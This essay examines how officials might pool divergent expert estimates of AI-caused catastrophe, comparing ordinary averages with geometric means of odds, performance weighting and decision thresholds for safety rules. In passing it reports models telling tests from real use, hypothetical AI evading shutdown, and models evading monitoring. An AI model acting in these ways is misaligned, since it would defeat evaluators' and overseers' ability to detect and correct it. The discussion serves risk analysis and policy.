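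Experts can also explain how a particular safeguard might fail, and others can test that explanation without accepting anyone's probability of extinction. If 50 experts took the same argument from one book, officials should count it once and check whether it is sound.

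## How should a decision maker combine opinions when the weights are uncertain?

In the 2023 collaboration, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. Nobody has shown which group deserves more weight. Officials who use these estimates to make decisions also have to choose a pooling rule, the formula that combines several probabilities into one. That choice can matter more than the weights, though some decisions are the same whichever rule they use.

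### Two ways to average 0.12% and 20%

The earlier examples used the ordinary average, which adds up each probability times its weight. The main alternative works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a 0.12% chance has odds of about 0.0012. If the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, the geometric mean of odds is

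pooled odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂

and the pooled probability is the pooled odds divided by 1 plus the pooled odds. With equal weights, the pooled odds are √(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.017, which is a probability of 1.7%. Statisticians call the two rules linear and logarithmic pooling, and according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) they are by far the most studied.

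| Weights (sceptics to concerned) | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| Equal | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 15.0% | 6.2% |

With equal weights, the ordinary average is about six times the geometric mean. It also barely changes when the sceptics become more confident. If they cut their estimate a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the ordinary average would stay at about 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.17%.

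*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats this sensitivity to low probabilities as a strength of logarithmic pooling, using the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. Suppose one person looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees anything. Each gives the bed they checked a 0.04% chance and the other two 49.98% each. The two searches have nearly ruled out the first two beds, but the ordinary average leaves the third at 49.98%, while logarithmic pooling gives it about 95%.

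### What each rule assumes

The monster example works because each person knows something the other doesn't. But the two camps on AI risk have already heard each other's arguments and still disagree about which way of thinking about AI is right. If officials think each camp's estimate has an even chance of being right, then by the laws of probability their own estimate must be the ordinary average: 0.5 × 0.12% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.06%.

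*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds one about consistency. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The ordinary average gives each event a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The figures can be rescaled to total 100%, but then the probability given to one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

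A single extreme answer can also dominate a geometric mean. At the start of the 2023 project, the lowest estimate among the sceptics was 0.0000001%. If it is pooled with an estimate of 20% at equal weights, the result is 0.0016%. By the end of the project the lowest estimate was 0.0001%, which raises the result to 0.05%, about 30 times as much. It is hard to see what evidence could distinguish between the two low estimates. The ordinary average is 10% with either.

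The ordinary average has the opposite weakness, because one careless high answer can pull it far too high. A reader of the essay imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain.

Both rules give the wrong estimate when experts have independent evidence. If two people start at 50% and each separately finds evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, their combined evidence should lower it to 10%, but any average of their answers is 25%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that how far to push a pooled forecast towards 0% or 100% depends on how much information the forecasters share. The two camps have heard the same arguments, so there is little reason to push their pooled forecast towards either extreme.

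### Which rule has been more accurate?

On questions that have resolved, the geometric mean of odds is usually slightly more accurate than the ordinary average. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this in 2014 using 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. On about 850 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean with equal weights had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the ordinary average (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores to 0.116 and 0.122, so the weights mattered more on those questions than the choice of averaging method.

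These results don't settle how to combine forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the ordinary average and the geometric mean usually differ by at most three percentage points, so such questions provide little evidence about which is better. A better test would use about 100 resolved questions on which two groups of forecasters were as far apart as the camps are. Around ten of the events should have happened if the ordinary average is right, and about two if the geometric mean is right, which is a large enough difference to detect. However, the questions would have to be about something other than AI catastrophe.

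Until someone runs that test, the ordinary average is the better default for combining the two camps, because they mostly disagree about which model of the future is correct. Within a camp, the median is safer, since one extreme answer hardly changes it. But when the camps are averaged, the one with the higher number has most of the influence on the result, so officials who use this average should examine the reasons for the 20% especially closely.

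### Starting from equal weights

In 2015 the journal *Risk Analysis* published an exchange about whether unequal weights are worth having. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is so difficult to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. They wrote mainly about Cooke's classical model but meant the argument to cover any weights that an outsider imposes on experts.

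In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) replied to an evaluation that, he said, had not used extensive public data on experts' performance. Those data later grew to cover 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and in them Cooke and colleagues found that weighting experts by performance gave more accurate medians than weighting them equally.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (2018), also argue that past performance can be a useful guide. Their data come from groups they ran within the much larger IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Over four years, 150 people in these groups answered 155 of the tournament's questions, most of which resolved within a year. From the third year, the researchers put the previous year's best performers into a separate group, without telling them, to help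 test whether they would stay ahead. Hanea and colleagues partly agree with Bolger and Rowe about the value of discussion before experts give their final answers. They also see reasons to avoid weights based on anything other than performance, such as citation counts or experts' ratings of themselves and each other.

These replies are a good answer to the claim that performance weights don't help on questions similar to the ones that set them. They don't show that measured skill carries over to AI catastrophe. Statisticians have a standard way to use a measurement they only partly trust, called shrinkage. They start from a default and move towards the measurement only as far as the evidence for it justifies. For weights, that means

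weight = equal weight + s × (performance weight − equal weight)

where s is 0 if the measured skill says nothing about the target question and 1 if it carries over completely. A rough guide to s is ρ × √R, from the earlier model of transfer, where R is the reliability of the record and ρ is the correlation between short-term and long-term skill. If R is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3, s is about 0.21.

Suppose one camp's record earned it 75% of the weight. Shrinkage would cut that to about 55%, with these results:

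| Camp with the better record | Rule | Full weights | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Ordinary average | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Concerned | Ordinary average | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| Sceptics | Geometric mean of odds | 0.45% | 1.3% |
| Concerned | Geometric mean of odds | 6.2% | 2.2% |

The 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that performance on seed questions transfers to forecasts of AI catastrophe, so a cautious official would set s at zero and keep the weights equal. For forecasts of next year's AI capabilities, or of a quantity very similar to those in a good set of seed questions, s could reasonably be much higher.

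Equal weighting here means giving each camp the same weight. If each person had the same weight instead, a camp could gain influence by recruiting more members, even if they added very little independent information.

### When the weights change the decision

Colson and Cooke repeat a warning from earlier research that quantifying uncertainty may not be worthwhile if it has little effect on the decision. The same goes for arguing about weights. An action is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above

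threshold = cost of the action / loss it would avert

where the loss averted is what the action would save on average if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. Take the earlier licensing rule, which cuts the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth and so averts $10 trillion. If the rule costs $20 billion, the threshold is 0.2%. It rises to 1% if the rule costs $100 billion and to 5% if it costs $500 billion.

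All three ordinary averages in the first table exceed the 1% and 5% thresholds, though 5.1% only just exceeds the second. Officials who accept ordinary averaging and that range of weights can therefore ignore the dispute over weights. Officials who prefer the geometric mean can't, because 0.45% is below both thresholds, 1.7% is between them, and 6.2% is above both.

When the weights are shrunk towards equality, however, every pooled figure is above 1%. With a 5% threshold, both ordinary averages are above it and both geometric means are below it, so the decision depends only on the pooling rule, not on which camp has the better record.

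It may be easier to ask how much weight the concerned group would need for the action to be worthwhile:

| Threshold | Weight needed, ordinary average | Weight needed, geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 40% |
| 5% | 25% | 71% |

An official using the ordinary average and a 1% threshold needs to know only whether the concerned group deserves at least 4.4% of the weight, so choosing between 30% and 70% doesn't change the decision. The $20 billion rule passes on all the pooled figures, although it fails on the sceptics' own estimate. An action with a threshold above about 15% fails on all the pooled figures.

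People also dispute the costs and benefits in this calculation. If the licensing rule cut the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, every threshold would be ten times as high, and the $100 billion version would be justified only if the risk were at least 10%. Better evidence about how well a safeguard works could therefore matter more to the decision than better weights.

### Alternatives to a single number

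Officials could publish each camp's estimate and explain the gap. For the 2023 groups, they would report 0.12% and 20%, and say that the groups disagree most about whether an AI would cause extinction without anyone intending it. This takes little effort and helps researchers see which disagreements to study. But someone still has to make the decision, and an official can quote whichever number supports a choice already made. Publishing the thresholds as well would make such selective quoting harder.

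Another approach is to look for measures that do acceptably well whichever camp is right. Suppose a modest rule costs $20 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth, while a strict rule costs $1 trillion and cuts it by half. If a catastrophe again costs $100 trillion, the expected results are:

| Measure | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Modest rule | Loses $8 billion | Gains $1.98 trillion |
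| Strict rule | Loses $940 billion | Gains $9 trillion |

The modest rule is easier for both camps to accept, since the sceptics can see its small expected loss as an insurance premium. But if the concerned group is right, choosing the modest rule over the strict one gives up about $7 trillion. A policy that nobody strongly objects to may be much too weak for the worst case.

Governments can also commit now to act if a crux is resolved in a particular way. For example, if researchers found that AI could survive on its own and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's risk estimate would be 1% and the median concerned participant's would be about 25%. Both estimates would then meet the threshold for the $100 billion licensing rule without any pooling. The strict rule requires a risk of at least 2%, so the median sceptic would still reject it.

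AI companies already make plans of roughly this kind. In 2025, 12 of them published or updated documents describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts. A commitment like this requires little until something triggers it, but the trigger may fail. The report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability. Evaluators might also discover the ability too late for the response to work, and a government or company can break its promise when keeping it becomes burdensome.

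Officials may prefer to pay for more information before choosing. With the camps weighted equally, the strict rule has an expected gain of about $4 trillion. If officials could first learn which camp was right, they would avoid the rule's $940 billion loss if it was the sceptics. Equal weighting gives that a 50% chance, so the information would be worth up to $470 billion.

Most research will be worth far less than that, because information has value only if it could change the choice. The strict rule remains the best option until the concerned group's weight falls below about 12%. If the two groups start with equal weights, reaching that point would take evidence favouring the sceptics by more than 7 to 1, but seven quiet years would favour them by only about 1.02 to 1.

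Waiting is risky too. If the concerned group is right and the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, the strict rule would remove about 0.13 percentage points of risk, worth $130 billion, for each year it is in place. But slowing AI development would also postpone its benefits, and it might give researchers very little extra time, as the forecasts about Anthropic's training delay suggest.

### What official bodies do

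The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't pool opinions on catastrophe. Its section on loss of control says that some experts find it implausible that AI systems will operate outside anyone's control, while others think this likely enough to deserve attention. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it.

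The report can list different groups' forecasts separately. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Pooling these would be uncontroversial, since the ordinary average (14%) and the geometric mean of odds (13%) are close.

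The report presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from a plateau to AI that matches or surpasses humans at cognitive tasks. It describes all four as plausible and gives none of them a probability. It makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. It describes planning for several scenarios as essential.

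Scenarios without probabilities avoid false precision, but they can go out of date without anyone having to admit it. In the OECD's plateau scenario, rapid gains stop after 2025. That is very hard to reconcile with AI settling the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but the report still lists the scenario as one of four plausible futures. If the OECD had published probabilities, it could now revise them.

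Climate scientists have more detailed rules for handling disagreement. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out how scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) should describe uncertainty. These scientists grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two grades without assigning a level of confidence.

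The guidance also covers how authors should reach their grades. They should decide early where to describe a range of views and where they need a collective one. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so the guidance suggests that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. Authors should then publish an account of the evidence and agreement behind each important finding. They should also pay attention to unlikely outcomes with large consequences.

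Under these rules, a finding about the chance of extinction from AI would probably get "limited evidence" and "low agreement", with no number. Authors would grade conditional findings separately. They could therefore express more confidence about how a safeguard would fail if a model evaded its monitoring than about whether any model will evade it.

The IPCC's verbal scale would be less useful for AI. "Unlikely" covers every probability from 0 to 33%, so it fits both 0.12% and 20%. An official with a 1% threshold could not tell from the word whether the risk was above or below that threshold.

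Nuclear engineers have to design a reactor to withstand a particular strength of shaking, even when experts disagree about what that strength should be. After different readings of the geology led to such disputes, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute sponsored a committee to write guidance on assessing earthquake hazards. Ake, Munson and colleagues (2018) revised that guidance in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. The choice of pooling rule can matter a great deal in this field too. A reviewer of one expert study for the NRC thought that the methods of combining the judgements would affect the recommended standards most.

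No government or AI company appears to have published weights for expert opinion on AI risk, though some may use them privately. The Forecasting Research Institute says its work has informed decisions at government agencies and leading AI companies, but that it can't disclose many details. An agency that uses weights could publish them with its pooling rule and decision threshold, so that outsiders could check whether different weights would have changed the decision.
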